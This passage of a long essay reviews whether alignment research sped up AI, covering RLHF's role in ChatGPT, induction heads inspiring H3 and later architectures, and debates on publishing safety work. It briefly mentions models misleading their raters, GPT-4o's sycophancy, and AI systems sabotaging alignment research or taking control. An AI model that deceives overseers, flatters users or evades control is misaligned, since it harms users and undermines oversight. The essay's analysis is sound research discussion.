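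Ouyang and colleagues compared the small InstructGPT with plain GPT-3, and found that people preferred the small model's outputs even when GPT-3 had a prompt with examples to help it follow instructions. The same chart includes a supervised model with 175 billion parameters, but only as the common opponent against which they measured every model. The small model was trained with both human demonstrations and reinforcement learning, and GPT-3 with neither. The comparison therefore shows that the whole procedure was powerful, but not how much reinforcement learning added to the demonstrations.

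A more relevant figure is that people preferred InstructGPT to a baseline, apparently the supervised model from the context, 73.4% of the time, a gap of about 1 on the preference formula's scale. Reinforcement learning clearly improved the answers, although people still preferred the baseline's about a quarter of the time.

The results also partly support Christiano's point about cheaper alternatives. With both models at 175 billion parameters, InstructGPT beat plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. In log-odds, its lead fell from about 1.7 to 0.9, so adding examples closed about half the gap.

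Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, also argued that the small model was probably overfitted, because OpenAI had trained it to please the same sort of people who then judged it. Ouyang and colleagues had partly checked for this. They found that raters who hadn't supplied any training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, so it had learned more than the tastes of particular individuals. But the new raters were still doing the same job for the same company, and paying customers may value other things. Ngo later conceded that overfitting could bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down".

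### How much did RLHF contribute to ChatGPT?

Christiano published his defence two months after ChatGPT came out. He argued that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with many obvious problems. He expected RLHF to become more important, but thought other people would have adopted it by then anyway. In a footnote added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

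He also thought the work had real benefits. Researchers could now study how the simple method fails, for instance when a model misleads the people who rate it, instead of arguing about it in theory. Debate and similar methods use the same machinery, and someone had to learn how to build it. But he admitted that he had badly miscalculated when he expected debate to become interesting with fairly small models, because it needed models about 100 times larger. Researchers could have left RLHF to others in the meantime and worked on something else.

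Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was "very confused" by the claim that RLHF mattered so little. He considered RLHF approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He thought supervised training would have been harder to control, especially when trying to stop a chatbot from saying controversial things. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a great deal since GPT-3. He also credited ChatGPT's success to its design as a conversational assistant, the fact that anyone could easily use it, and the public's ignorance of how good language models had already become.

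Comparing two versions of GPT-3.5 offers a partial test. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the model outputs that human reviewers rated highest. It trained text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. One participant found ChatGPT much better at dialogue than text-davinci-002, and another thought it roughly equal to text-davinci-003. But OpenAI may also have changed the training data between the two versions. Both versions also depended on human ratings, so comparing them can't show what OpenAI would have built if nobody had worked on human feedback.

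Then Microsoft released its Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which became notorious for hostile and bizarre replies. Habryka, and later Ngo, took this as evidence of what happens without RLHF. That reading depends on a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier supervised models did not. Branwen's more useful point was that average scores on ordinary tasks are a poor guide to how a chatbot behaves when thousands of people try to provoke it. For a large company, one appalling answer may matter more than a slight improvement in the typical one, so RLHF could have been commercially decisive even if it made only a modest difference on average.

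Habryka and Christiano also estimated the size of the effect. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had added the equivalent of \$10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano found that unreasonable until he learned that Habryka was counting total investment of \$200–500 billion, of which \$10 billion is 2–5%. If progress were proportional to spending, one year of such an increase would bring it forward by one to two and a half weeks. Christiano guessed less than a week for a one-year increase, and one to four weeks for the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly towards artificial general intelligence and feared a race between Microsoft and Google. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, or at least four to eight weeks.

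Nobody can check these guesses, but they narrow the disagreement. Neither man thought RLHF had brought powerful AI forward by years. A few weeks could still matter a lot to someone who values each week of preparation, and more competitors could do harm beyond the lost time.

Another participant objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did little good as well as little harm. Christiano answered that most research matters because it makes things happen sooner or differently. That is a fair answer, but it applies to harms as well. If he counts the benefit of having RLHF a year early, he also has to count the extra year of commercial use.

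### Would delay have stored up faster progress?

Christiano also argued that some acceleration could be good. If researchers hold back an easy improvement, the resources for rapid progress build up unused, which is called an overhang, and AI advances abruptly when somebody finally makes the improvement. He would rather have training runs cost \$10 billion than \$1 billion by the time AI can transform society, because companies would have less room to scale up suddenly. He expected most useful safety work to happen once researchers could study systems close to the dangerous level, so he thought progress should be slow at that point.

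For example, suppose companies could eventually spend \$100 billion on a training run. If they are spending \$10 billion when AI becomes dangerous, they can still increase that tenfold. If they are spending \$1 billion, they can increase it a hundredfold, perhaps quickly. The danger arrives earlier in the first case, but the dangerous period may last longer. This advantage depends on the \$100 billion limit staying fixed. If early success persuades investors to raise it to \$1 trillion, companies spending \$10 billion can again increase spending a hundredfold, and the danger has come sooner with no offsetting benefit.

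Ngo thinks something like this happened. ChatGPT drew many billions of dollars into AI, and AI investment made up 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had argued that faster progress would help avoid an excess of unused computing power. Ngo was shocked to learn later that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories. He complains that people used the argument about unused computing power to justify speeding up whichever part of AI they worked on, while assuming that some other part would hold progress back.

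One reader defended the overhang argument by pointing out that it concerns the speed of progress at a given level of capability, so showing that AI arrived earlier doesn't refute it. Ngo had argued that the overhang argument makes little sense for people who now expect a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own software so fast that progress no longer depends on more chips. The same reader replied that even this would go more slowly with fewer chips. Another defender thought the hardware boom would have come whenever the race began, and that a later boom would have been steeper.

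But another participant expected self-improvement to be fastest when hardware was growing fastest, which would mean that people who tried to use up the overhang early chose almost the worst possible time. Someone who had once found the argument extremely convincing also took recent events as evidence against it. The investment boom undermines the assumption that early progress uses up a fixed stock of resources, and Christiano's argument depends on something close to that. But the boom doesn't prove that delay would have been better, since a later boom might have been even larger.

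### Ngo's charge and the answers to it

Ngo cares more about how alignment researchers reasoned than about the number of weeks. He isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, but he charges that people who said they wanted to advance alignment relative to capabilities ended up doing much of the most important capabilities work, and found reasons to call it alignment. He calls this tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goal "pessimization". He thinks estimates of what would have happened otherwise are flexible enough to justify almost anything, especially for people whose jobs bring money and prestige. He finds it suspicious that Christiano, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, didn't discuss its dramatic results in his defence.

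The fullest answer came from Sam Marks, who leads the scalable oversight team at Anthropic and described himself as a central example of the people Ngo wants to persuade. Marks defended trying RLHF before debate because, without the simpler method for comparison, researchers couldn't tell whether debate worked because of the arguments or just because people had given feedback. He also thought it almost inevitable that progress in alignment would help companies sell AI, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment failures. The fact that RLHF was profitable is therefore not enough to show that it was a mistake.

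Marks accepted many of Ngo's examples of acceleration, and called the overhang arguments bad or half-baked in retrospect. But he thought Ngo had given too little weight to the benefits. He argued that current systems cause far less havoc than they could, often write out their reasoning in language people can read, and can help with safety research. Marks believed that earlier alignment work, including the choice to build AI from language models, had probably contributed to these benefits. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but attributed most of them to luck.

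Irving had written about the problem before Ngo's essay, when explaining why he joined the UK government's AI Security Institute. He said that technical safety work at AI companies both improves safety and speeds up AI. He thought the argument for doing this work was often correct, but he was uncomfortable relying on that argument every day.

Ngo revised some of his account in response to readers. He had claimed that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was unwilling to hold back OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with size. He withdrew the claim after readers supplied evidence that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months. Another reader recalled that Yudkowsky, a critic of the AI companies, had praised an OpenAI paper that followed up the early RLHF work by measuring how the method breaks down when a model is trained too hard against the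 reward model. Ngo said this moved him somewhat towards seeing RLHF as a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight. These changes don't alter his main history, but they weaken the suggestion that anyone honest would have seen the problem in advance.

### Publishing, building and launching

Three things could have caused the acceleration: the publication of RLHF, alignment researchers' work on products inside companies, and OpenAI's decision to launch ChatGPT. People debating the question often treat them as one. The harm from an exfohazard comes from an alignment result spreading to other people, so only publication fits the definition.

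For several years, publication alone seems to have done little to spread RLHF. The 2017 paper was public, but the only capabilities-focused labs Habryka could name that had built their own RLHF systems before ChatGPT were OpenAI and Anthropic, whose staff largely came from OpenAI. He overlooked DeepMind's Sparrow, but Irving had also brought his experience to DeepMind from OpenAI. The method apparently spread more through people changing jobs than through outsiders reading papers. Publication may have mattered more after ChatGPT launched, when competitors knew that a chatbot would be popular and could look up how OpenAI had trained InstructGPT. Nobody in the debate estimated how much time that saved them.

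Ngo's best evidence is about work inside companies. By his account, Amodei pushed OpenAI to build GPT-2 and GPT-3 partly because RLHF needed models capable enough to discuss human values. Irving recalled that when the team couldn't get language models to obey instructions, they decided to make the models stronger. Irving's later arrival at DeepMind led the company, which had paid little attention to language models, to start building them. Christiano came close to agreeing with Ngo, since he thought the best argument that safety researchers had done harm was their part in training language models, rather than RLHF. None of this required publication, because OpenAI could have used the alignment team's results even if the team had kept every paper secret.

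Launching ChatGPT was a separate decision. Christiano, who thought RLHF had made little difference, still considered it reasonable to call the release "a really destructive decision". Amodei has said that Anthropic had a working chatbot before ChatGPT and held it back for fear of starting a race. If so, a company could have both the method and a product without launching it. Competitors did learn from the launch that people wanted such a product, but this was information about the market rather than an alignment result.

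### Is the pattern repeating?

Ngo thinks scalable oversight will be the next alignment project to advance capabilities. A developer can easily train a model on mathematics problems with known answers, but scoring a report on why a computer system failed is much harder. A method that helps people judge such reports could help them catch a model that is hiding something. The developer could also use its scores to train models to write better reports. Ngo expects these methods to work well enough to improve current models, but not well enough to supervise much more capable ones.

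The commercial part of this prediction already has some support. Marks, who heads a leading scalable oversight team, wrote in 2026 that he had recently been publishing less of his work. Some of the unpublished work was routine or involved confidential details of Anthropic's training. But some also made models more commercially valuable, and to publish it he would have had to argue with colleagues who wanted to win the commercial race or feared helping competitors go faster. By his account, then, part of the team's research has both alignment and commercial uses, as RLHF does. The claim that the methods will fail on much more capable systems is still a forecast.

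Ngo makes a similar complaint about attempts to automate alignment research. An earlier post of his, quoted in *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, had already listed such attempts as likely repeats of past mistakes. A model that is better at alignment research will probably be better at capabilities research too, because both involve forming hypotheses, writing code and interpreting experiments. Ngo suspects that if people had tried to automate alignment research a few years earlier, they might have invented reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

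Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran an experiment in which AI agents worked to reduce alignment failures. It supports the hope that AI can do useful alignment work, at least when there is a test to measure success. But a developer could use the same skill to advance capabilities, by asking similar agents to improve a capabilities benchmark score instead.

Marks hopes that each generation of AI will help researchers make the next one safe, so that even small improvements in alignment are worth having. For this to work, each generation must be capable enough to help and must not sabotage the research. Ngo objects that developers have no reliable measure of how close a system is to taking control, and could keep believing the plan was working until it failed.

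If scalable oversight and automated research follow RLHF's path from alignment research to commercial use, publication may matter less this time. Marks's team already withholds some of its results, which makes them harder for competitors to copy, but Anthropic can still use them in its own models.

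## Has interpretability research made AI systems more capable?

RLHF spread largely through people who changed jobs. A case from interpretability research fits the definition of an exfohazard better, because outsiders used a published paper to build something. In March 2022, researchers at Anthropic described how language models continue repeated patterns. By December, a group based mainly at Stanford had drawn on that work to design a more computationally efficient alternative to the central component of most language models.

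### Induction heads

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of these models are transformers. Their central operation, attention, lets a model use information from any earlier token when it predicts the next one, and each layer has several attention heads that do this side by side. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied pairs of heads that work together to complete patterns. Suppose a model has read "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". The first head has already added to each token some information about the token before it, so "sat" carries a trace of "cat". The second head, the induction head, looks for an earlier token with a trace of the current one. It finds "sat" and copies it, which makes "sat" a more likely next word. In symbols, the rule is

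$$A\;B\;\dots\;A \rightarrow B.$$

The rule works for any A and B, so Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by showing models repeated sequences of random tokens, which no model could have memorized.

Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads, which copy phrases from earlier in the text, also work in looser ways that account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. In-context learning lets people teach a model a task by putting a few examples in the prompt. In the transformers they studied, induction heads appeared early in training, just as in-context learning suddenly improved. When the researchers changed the architecture in a way that shifted the timing of one, the timing of the other shifted too. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models they had only correlations,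 and they called their case circumstantial.

The stated reason for the research was that understanding the structures that produce a model's outputs might help people fix its current safety problems more systematically and anticipate those of stronger models.

### From induction heads to H3

Attention is expensive on long texts because it compares every token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the number of tokens, $n^2$. A state space model (SSM) avoids this by keeping a summary of fixed size, called the state, and updating it at each token. If $u_i$ is the input at step $i$, $x_i$ the state and $y_i$ the output, the simplest version is

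$$x_i = A x_{i-1} + B u_i, \qquad y_i = C x_i,$$

where training sets the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$. Each output is then a weighted sum of all the inputs so far. A standard algorithm, the fast Fourier transform, can compute all of these sums together in about $n \log n$ steps. Ignoring constants, attention costs more by a factor of

$$\frac{n^2}{n \log_2 n} = \frac{n}{\log_2 n}.$$

This is about 100 at 1,000 tokens and about 6,000 at 100,000 tokens.

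Real savings are much smaller, because AI chips are very good at the matrix multiplications in attention and worse at Fourier transforms. Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, timed a later design with the same $n \log n$ growth against a highly optimized version of attention. The later design was only twice as fast at 8,192 tokens, where the formula gives a factor of 630, and 100 times as fast at about 64,000 tokens, where the formula gives roughly 4,000. It was slower on short texts.

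The bigger problem in 2022 was that state space models (SSMs) were bad at language. To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, borrowed two toy tasks from research on induction heads. In the first, a special marker appears in a string of letters, and when it appears again the model has to name the letter that followed it the first time. The second, associative recall, uses several pairs, so given "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", the model should answer 2. Small attention models solved both tasks perfectly. On the marker task, one existing SSM scored 35.6% and another 6.8%, barely better than guessing. Fu and colleagues concluded that SSMs lacked the ability to remember what came just after a particular token and to compare tokens from different parts of a sequence.

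They designed a new layer, H3, to supply both. Like attention, it first computes three versions of the input, called $Q$, $K$ and $V$. It then combines them as

$$Q \odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\bigl(\mathrm{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\bigr),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Take the part of the layer that handles the letter "a" in the example. The shift SSM delays $K$ by one step, so its signal for "a" arrives while the layer is reading the 2. Multiplying by this signal lets the 2 through and blocks 4, 3 and 1, which followed other letters. The diagonal SSM then holds the 2 for the rest of the sequence. When "a" comes up again, $Q$ switches on and the second multiplication releases the 2.

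H3 works very much like induction heads. Its shift makes the previous token available, as the first head does, and its multiplications perform the comparison. H3 scored 100% on the marker task and 99.8% on associative recall.

### How well H3 and Hyena worked

Fu and colleagues then trained models with about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text and compared their perplexity, for which lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 20 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

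| Type of layer | Perplexity without attention | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| S4D (an earlier SSM) | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces (an earlier SSM) | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer (attention in every layer) | not applicable | 20.6 |

Without any attention, H3 closed 3.0 of the 3.4 points between Gated State Spaces and the transformer. A hybrid that kept attention in two of its 12 layers beat the transformer by one point. Fu and colleagues scaled the hybrid to 2.7 billion parameters, and it had a perplexity of 5.4 on a large mixed collection of text, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size. A hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar transformer.

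The version without attention was weaker than its perplexity suggests. With no examples in the prompt, it averaged 40.4% on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, while two transformers of its size scored about 50%.

The table also shows that the idea from induction heads helped a lot in a model without attention but contributed very little to the best model, the H3 hybrid. Gated State Spaces had failed the marker task, but with two attention layers it was only 0.2 points behind the H3 hybrid. A couple of attention layers can apparently do the recall that H3 was built for.

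Hyena followed in February 2023 and includes H3 as a special case. It alternates multiplications with long weighted sums over the sequence, as many times as the designer chooses, and a small neural network generates the weights. Poli and colleagues also made the toy tasks harder. On associative recall with sequences of 131,000 tokens, Hyena scored 97.2% and H3 scored 0.6%. In language modelling, a Hyena model with 355 million parameters came within 0.1 points of a transformer's perplexity and used about 18% less computation in training (rounded to 20% in the paper). For models less than half that size, the saving was negligible.

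### Chan's reply and what happened next

H3 alarmed some alignment researchers on Twitter. Partly because of it, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, who both worked on alignment, asked colleagues in 2023 whether people should publish interpretability research. A forum writer later called H3 the first real example of a danger that had been mostly theoretical, but doubted that such architectures would become the state of the art.

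Chan thought H3 shouldn't change anyone's mind much in either direction. People had credited interpretability with capability advances before, but as far as Chan knew in 2023, none had contributed to the best models or lasted as models grew. Chan connected this to the "bitter lesson", the observation that simple methods with more computing power usually beat designs that rely on human insight. Chan still didn't conclude that everything was safe to publish, because so few advances last that each case gives little evidence, and a single lasting one could have a very large effect.

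Results from December 2023 seemed to support Chan's view. Researchers from the Stanford lab behind H3 trained 17 language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Hazy Research's *Zoology (Blogpost 1)* (2023) reports that gated convolutions, the family that includes H3 and Hyena, struggled with recall on real language. In the same month, *Mamba* (2023) introduced a selective SSM, whose updates depend on the content of each token. In one experiment, models had to copy chosen tokens and ignore the rest. Replacing an older SSM with the selective one raised the score from 57.0% to 99.7% in H3's overall design and from 56.4% to 99.8% in Mamba's. The gain clearly came from the selective SSM, and the choice between the two surrounding designs made no difference.

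H3's ideas reappeared in Mamba, however. *A Survey on Visual Mamba* (2024) describes Mamba's basic block as H3's architecture merged with another standard component, with an added short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it. Poli and colleagues point out that H3's shift SSM is effectively a short convolution too.

Short convolutions then became standard. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li et al., 2026) reports that people had thought them essential for this kind of model. Its own design removes the separate convolution, but only after changing the state update to combine the current input with the previous one and adding some bias terms. *2Mamba2Furious* (2026) tested the parts of Mamba-2 one at a time and found that the convolution was one of the two that mattered most. Its simplified model kept a convolution of width two, which combines each token with the one before it, as an induction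 head needs its partner to do. Adding one of Mamba-2's multiplicative gates back to the simplified model slightly lowered its accuracy.

Lahoti and colleagues list several large hybrid models, from NVIDIA, Tencent and others, that now use these layers and match pure transformers at much lower cost. In 2025, *Kimi Linear* reported a hybrid that outperformed full attention in like-for-like comparisons. Its main component, Kimi Delta Attention, is now in Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The architecture diagram in Kimi (2026) shows convolution steps inside that component. On release in July 2026, K3 ranked third on one widely used index of model ability and first among open models, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* (2026).

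Chan's statement was reasonable in 2023 but may no longer be true. The component that H3's designers used to imitate induction heads, or one with the same function, is now part of a model about a thousand times larger than any they trained. The forum writer's doubt about the architecture is also harder to justify now, since K3 trailed only the strongest closed models.

### Did the advance depend on induction heads?

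A component can survive even if the research behind it made little difference. Most of H3's ingredients were already available. Fu and colleagues describe their layer as loosely inspired by linear attention, a form of attention that needs less compute, and took the multiplications from it. They trace associative recall to a 2016 paper. Gated State Spaces had already appeared in a hybrid with attention. The Attention-Free Transformer, a 2021 design, had combined gating with an ordinary convolution before Anthropic published on induction heads. Someone looking for a good SSM for language could well have tried a short convolution anyway.

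Many of the newest layers' strengths also come from elsewhere. When Kimi Delta Attention reads a token, it looks up the value stored under that token's key, compares it with the new value, and writes in only the difference. Lahoti and colleagues credit an earlier version of this method partly to a 2021 paper. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports gains of about 2–6 percentage points in mathematics from replacing that earlier version with Kimi's, whose main novelty is finer control over what the layer forgets. The technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) estimates that the model gets about 2.5 times as much from its training resources as its predecessor did. But this figure covers many changes at once, so the convolutions' share of the gain is unknown.

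The recent hybrids also still rely on attention. The AliceAI model has one full-attention layer for every three layers that need less computation. *Chimera* (2026), a design for image generators with the same ratio, cites a theoretical analysis in which the combination works because the lighter layers track changing states and full attention supplies recall. Other developers restrict attention to a window of recent tokens, as *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) describes, which keeps memory use constant however long the text is. H3's designers had tried to get recall without attention, but developers of the hybrids with full attention mostly gave up on that and kept some attention for recall.

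Like citations, authors' statements about their influences can't show what they would have built without the earlier work. The forum writer supported the claim that induction heads inspired H3 by quoting an appendix sentence in which Fu and colleagues credit Olsson and colleagues with an explanation of how attention solves associative recall, but don't mention H3's design. The main text has better evidence, because Fu and colleagues say there that the toy tasks motivated the new layer. Poli and colleagues thank interpretability researchers for inspiration.

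The toy tasks may have been the more lasting contribution. Training a language model to test a new layer takes a lot of compute, while training a two-layer model on a recall task takes almost none. Olsson and colleagues had given designers reason to think such tasks matter for real language, and Poli and colleagues found that designs ranked the same way on their toy tasks as on ordinary text. *Mamba* used an induction-heads task, in which a model that has seen "Harry Potter" should predict "Potter" the next time it sees "Harry", and tested the model on sequences of up to a million tokens. Hazy Research used associative recall to work out what was wrong with the H3 family. Designers could have taken associative recall from the 2016 paper, but they apparently paid much more attention to it after 2022. If interpretability sped up this line of research, it probably did so by helping engineers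 discard bad designs with little compute, and that effect is almost impossible to trace in a finished model.

### Potts's list of improvements

Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist, thinks such benefits are common. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he defends the field against people who dismiss it as useless in practice. Hobbhahn and Chan worried that interpretability would improve models, whereas Potts cites the improvements as evidence of the field's value.

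Potts's examples support the causal claim to different degrees. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a method for seeing what an image classifier responds to, and used it to find a better classifier. The connection is clear because the same people did the analysis and made the improvement. Register tokens are nearly as convincing an example. Researchers found that vision transformers were using unimportant patches of an image as scratch space, and the fix followed almost directly: they gave the models spare tokens for that purpose. Potts also says that the discovery of induction heads led to H3 and to BASED, a later architecture, but that link is weaker for the reasons already given.

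Potts also cites work on how transformers represent word order. Early methods worked poorly on long texts, and researchers who studied the problem carefully found better ones, which helped make today's long context windows possible. Potts uses this example to answer the bitter lesson, because the new methods were simple and worked at scale. The 2023 discussion also included improved position encodings in a list of rare insights that had survived scaling. But Potts counts this work as interpretability only under a broad definition that includes informal analysis and experiments guided by intuition. By that definition, almost any careful engineer does interpretability research, so the example is little evidence of what happens when alignment researchers publish.

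Potts is much less positive about interpretability's effect on safety. In 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic. People noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the instructions the model receives. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to look inside the network. Potts had hoped for a case in which interpretability made a model safer, but admitted that he still had none. Interpretability has fairly clearly led to several model improvements but no comparable gain in safety, which is uncomfortable for anyone weighing the risks of publication.

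### Interpretability as part of training

Interpretability research would contribute to capabilities much more directly if developers used its tools in training. Goodfire is openly trying to do this in its work on hallucinations. The largest developers reveal little about how they train their main models, so outsiders can't easily tell whether any of them has gone further. The sycophancy episode suggests that in 2025 OpenAI did not yet routinely use such tools to catch and fix bad updates.

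Neel Nanda, a coauthor of the induction-heads paper who later joined Google DeepMind, thought in 2023 that combining interpretability with RLHF could easily improve both alignment and capabilities. He still wanted researchers to try it, to learn whether it works or merely breaks the interpretability tools and makes a model's failures harder to see. If it works, developers can use it directly, and it will no longer matter much whether an outside engineer reads the right paper.

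### Should the research stay open?

Hobbhahn and Chan suspected that interpretability had done little for capabilities because it wasn't yet good enough to do much for anything. They expected it to become more useful for alignment and capabilities together. If so, the lack of harm so far doesn't show that future work will be safe to publish. Neither does a researcher's own experience of publishing several minor results without incident, because a few major findings will probably do most of both the good and the harm.

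In 2023, Nate Soares of MIRI argued that interpretability researchers would have to start working privately before their work led to serious capability improvements. He expected that if the field ever succeeded well enough to matter, those improvements would come before it made anyone safe. He supported interpretability, thought it was not close to dangerous insights, and agreed that secrecy would slow its growth. He favored a network across organisations whose members would share results freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities, but he thought it far more urgent to stop people publishing direct capabilities research.

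Lucius Bushnaq, whom Hobbhahn and Chan also consulted, explained why success might be so dangerous. He guessed that proper alignment requires understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, without training, that performs about as well as GPT-2. Engineers found current architectures mostly by guesswork, so he saw little reason to think they come close to what the hardware allows. Anyone who understood language models that well could probably build something far better.

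Nanda agreed that real success would help both alignment and capabilities, and he named induction heads as an example of the direct effects that concerned him. But he thought the field had a great deal to learn and needed many people, including academics who are excited about capabilities, so barriers to sharing would be toxic and "do no harm" was too high a standard. He also considered it a gain whenever a capabilities researcher switched to interpretability. He cared more about which projects people choose than about what they publish, because a result too harmful to release was probably the wrong thing to work on. He suggested asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without teaching anyone much about how models work.

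The induction heads paper would have been hard to judge by that test. People learned a great deal from it about how models work, and another group took nine months to turn it into a design. Soares's plan has a similar problem. He did not say how researchers would recognize that it was time to close, and the importance of a finding may become clear only after someone else has used it. A large academic field would also be hard to close at short notice. Potts's advice adds to the difficulty, because he wants interpretability researchers to produce more improvements to models and to diversify away from safety. Nanda, by contrast, said in 2023 that he would be sad if making models better became the way to gain status in the field.

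One critic, who thought interpretability did more harm than good overall, argued that any general insight will tend to help capabilities more than alignment, because capabilities are easier to advance and have more people working on them. Another participant pointed out that this doesn't follow, since one more way to make models capable may add little if many already exist, whereas the first workable approach to alignment could be enormously valuable. The reply is logically sound, but H3's history shows that engineers did find another idea useful.

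The same critic suggested, as a compromise, that researchers could lower the risk by studying models' values rather than how networks compute. Anthropic had tried to understand transformers in general, and other people used the results to design architectures. A group studying how models represent values had instead produced activation addition, a way to steer a model by adding a chosen pattern to its internal signals. Chan objected that it was unfair to fault ambitious research for not solving specific problems immediately, and someone else added that broad research is more likely to reveal problems nobody has thought of. A very similar steering method was also a counterexample, because it grew out of general research on a network trained to play the board game Othello.

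Research on safety-related subjects can also have unsafe results. One participant worried that research on when models show awareness of their own situation could help developers make that awareness much stronger. Chan replied that developers could probably learn more by testing the models' behaviour. Research aimed at values may be less likely to lead to a more efficient architecture, but Potts lists better steering among the ways interpretability has improved models, and steering has an obvious commercial use.

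## When do the gains from publishing exceed the harms?

RLHF and the paper on induction heads helped both AI developers and alignment researchers, so a decision about publishing has to compare the two effects. The usual standard is differential progress, which means speeding up alignment relative to capabilities. People who accept this standard still reach opposite conclusions about what to publish.

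### Leake's case against publishing

Leake (2024) assumes that alignment research has to succeed before someone builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. Leake therefore wants researchers to ask whether a result helps alignment more than it helps capabilities.

Leake expects the harms of publishing to exceed the gains for nearly all AI research, partly because capabilities research has far more people and resources, so most people who can use a published insight will use it to build stronger systems. A 2025 count found about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety, when OpenAI alone had about 3,000 employees. The safety workforce was growing by about 21% a year, and one reader guessed that the capabilities workforce was growing by 30–40%.

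Leake also thinks that aligning a superintelligence is much harder than building one, and that more of the alignment work has to be done in sequence. A few small changes can make a safe design unsafe, so research on safe designs usually helps capabilities too. Leake adds that alignment researchers may need publications less than capabilities researchers do. If people who worry about alignment tend to reason more clearly, they are more likely to have had the important ideas already.

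Lawrence Chan thought alignment researchers probably needed outside ideas more than capabilities researchers did. A capabilities researcher can change a model and measure whether its predictions improve. Nobody has an equivalent test for a theory of how AI systems become deceptive, so its author depends more on colleagues to find the mistakes.

Finally, Leake argues that researchers can't excuse a publication by saying that its effect is small, because the chance of catastrophe depends on many small effects and a small step in the wrong direction is still wrong. One reader objected that people who tolerate no help to capabilities could never discuss AI in a group. Leake's principle is correct if it refers to the net effect, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether that effect is good or bad. For a minor paper, the uncertainty about the benefits and harms may be much larger than the difference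 between them.

Leake made exceptions for research on what goals an AI should have (as opposed to how to give it a goal), on decision theory, and on corrigibility (designing systems that accept correction). To Leake, this work seemed mostly good to publish, though some of it could still backfire if an irresponsible company saw a quick profit in it. In the discussion, Leake agreed that people should publish when the expected benefits exceed the expected harms, but thought that many were getting this calculation wrong or not doing it.

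### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied with a rough calculation. He assumed that capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers by more than ten to one and that the two groups are equally talented. On those assumptions, capabilities would advance less than 10% faster if every safety researcher switched to working on them full-time. Safety researchers who aren't trying to advance capabilities should speed them up even less. But if they stopped publishing, safety research might slow down by half.

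The 50% figure was an assumption. Still, the calculation shows that Leake's point about numbers can support publishing. A small field can't add much to a large one, but its members may depend heavily on each other's results. Another forum user guessed that there were 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people advancing capabilities. At that ratio, safety researchers could add at most about 1%.

The calculation assumes equal talent, and that safety ideas are worth no more to developers than ordinary capabilities ideas. A participant replied that one safety idea can be worth far more, and gave RLHF as an example, which Greenblatt disputed. He agreed that his conclusion would fail if safety researchers made discoveries that others wouldn't soon have made, and that did much more for capabilities and profit than work aimed directly at those goals. He doubted this was happening. He thought it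 plausible that people concerned about safety had substantially sped up AI in the past, but by doing capabilities research directly.

Chan mentioned, but didn't believe, the argument that a few safety researchers who think hard about how models work might contribute more than their numbers suggest, because the rest of the field spends too much time tinkering and too little thinking. Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, argued that good capabilities ideas are harder to find than Leake supposed, and that researchers ignore most untested ideas because there are so many and they don't know which ones work. By that argument, a speculative post is fairly safe, but a tested method that makes training cheaper deserves much more caution.

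Another reader objected that modelling the two fields with a few percentages ignores what people know about the research itself. This objection matters most for a single paper, because Greenblatt estimated the effect of a whole field's publishing habits, and a researcher who has found a cheaper way to train models knows that the result is not typical.

### A worked example

Suppose capabilities would reach the dangerous level in 10 years if safety researchers published nothing, and that their publications speed this up by 10%, the top of Greenblatt's range. With publishing, it takes $10/1.1$, or about 9.1 years. Suppose also that alignment takes 9 years with publishing and 18 years without it, because work goes half as fast. Alignment is then finished about a month before capabilities become dangerous if researchers publish, and eight years after if they don't.

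Secrecy gives the better outcome if it delays alignment much less. The second pair of rows below assumes that alignment takes 9.3 years with publishing and only 5% longer without it.

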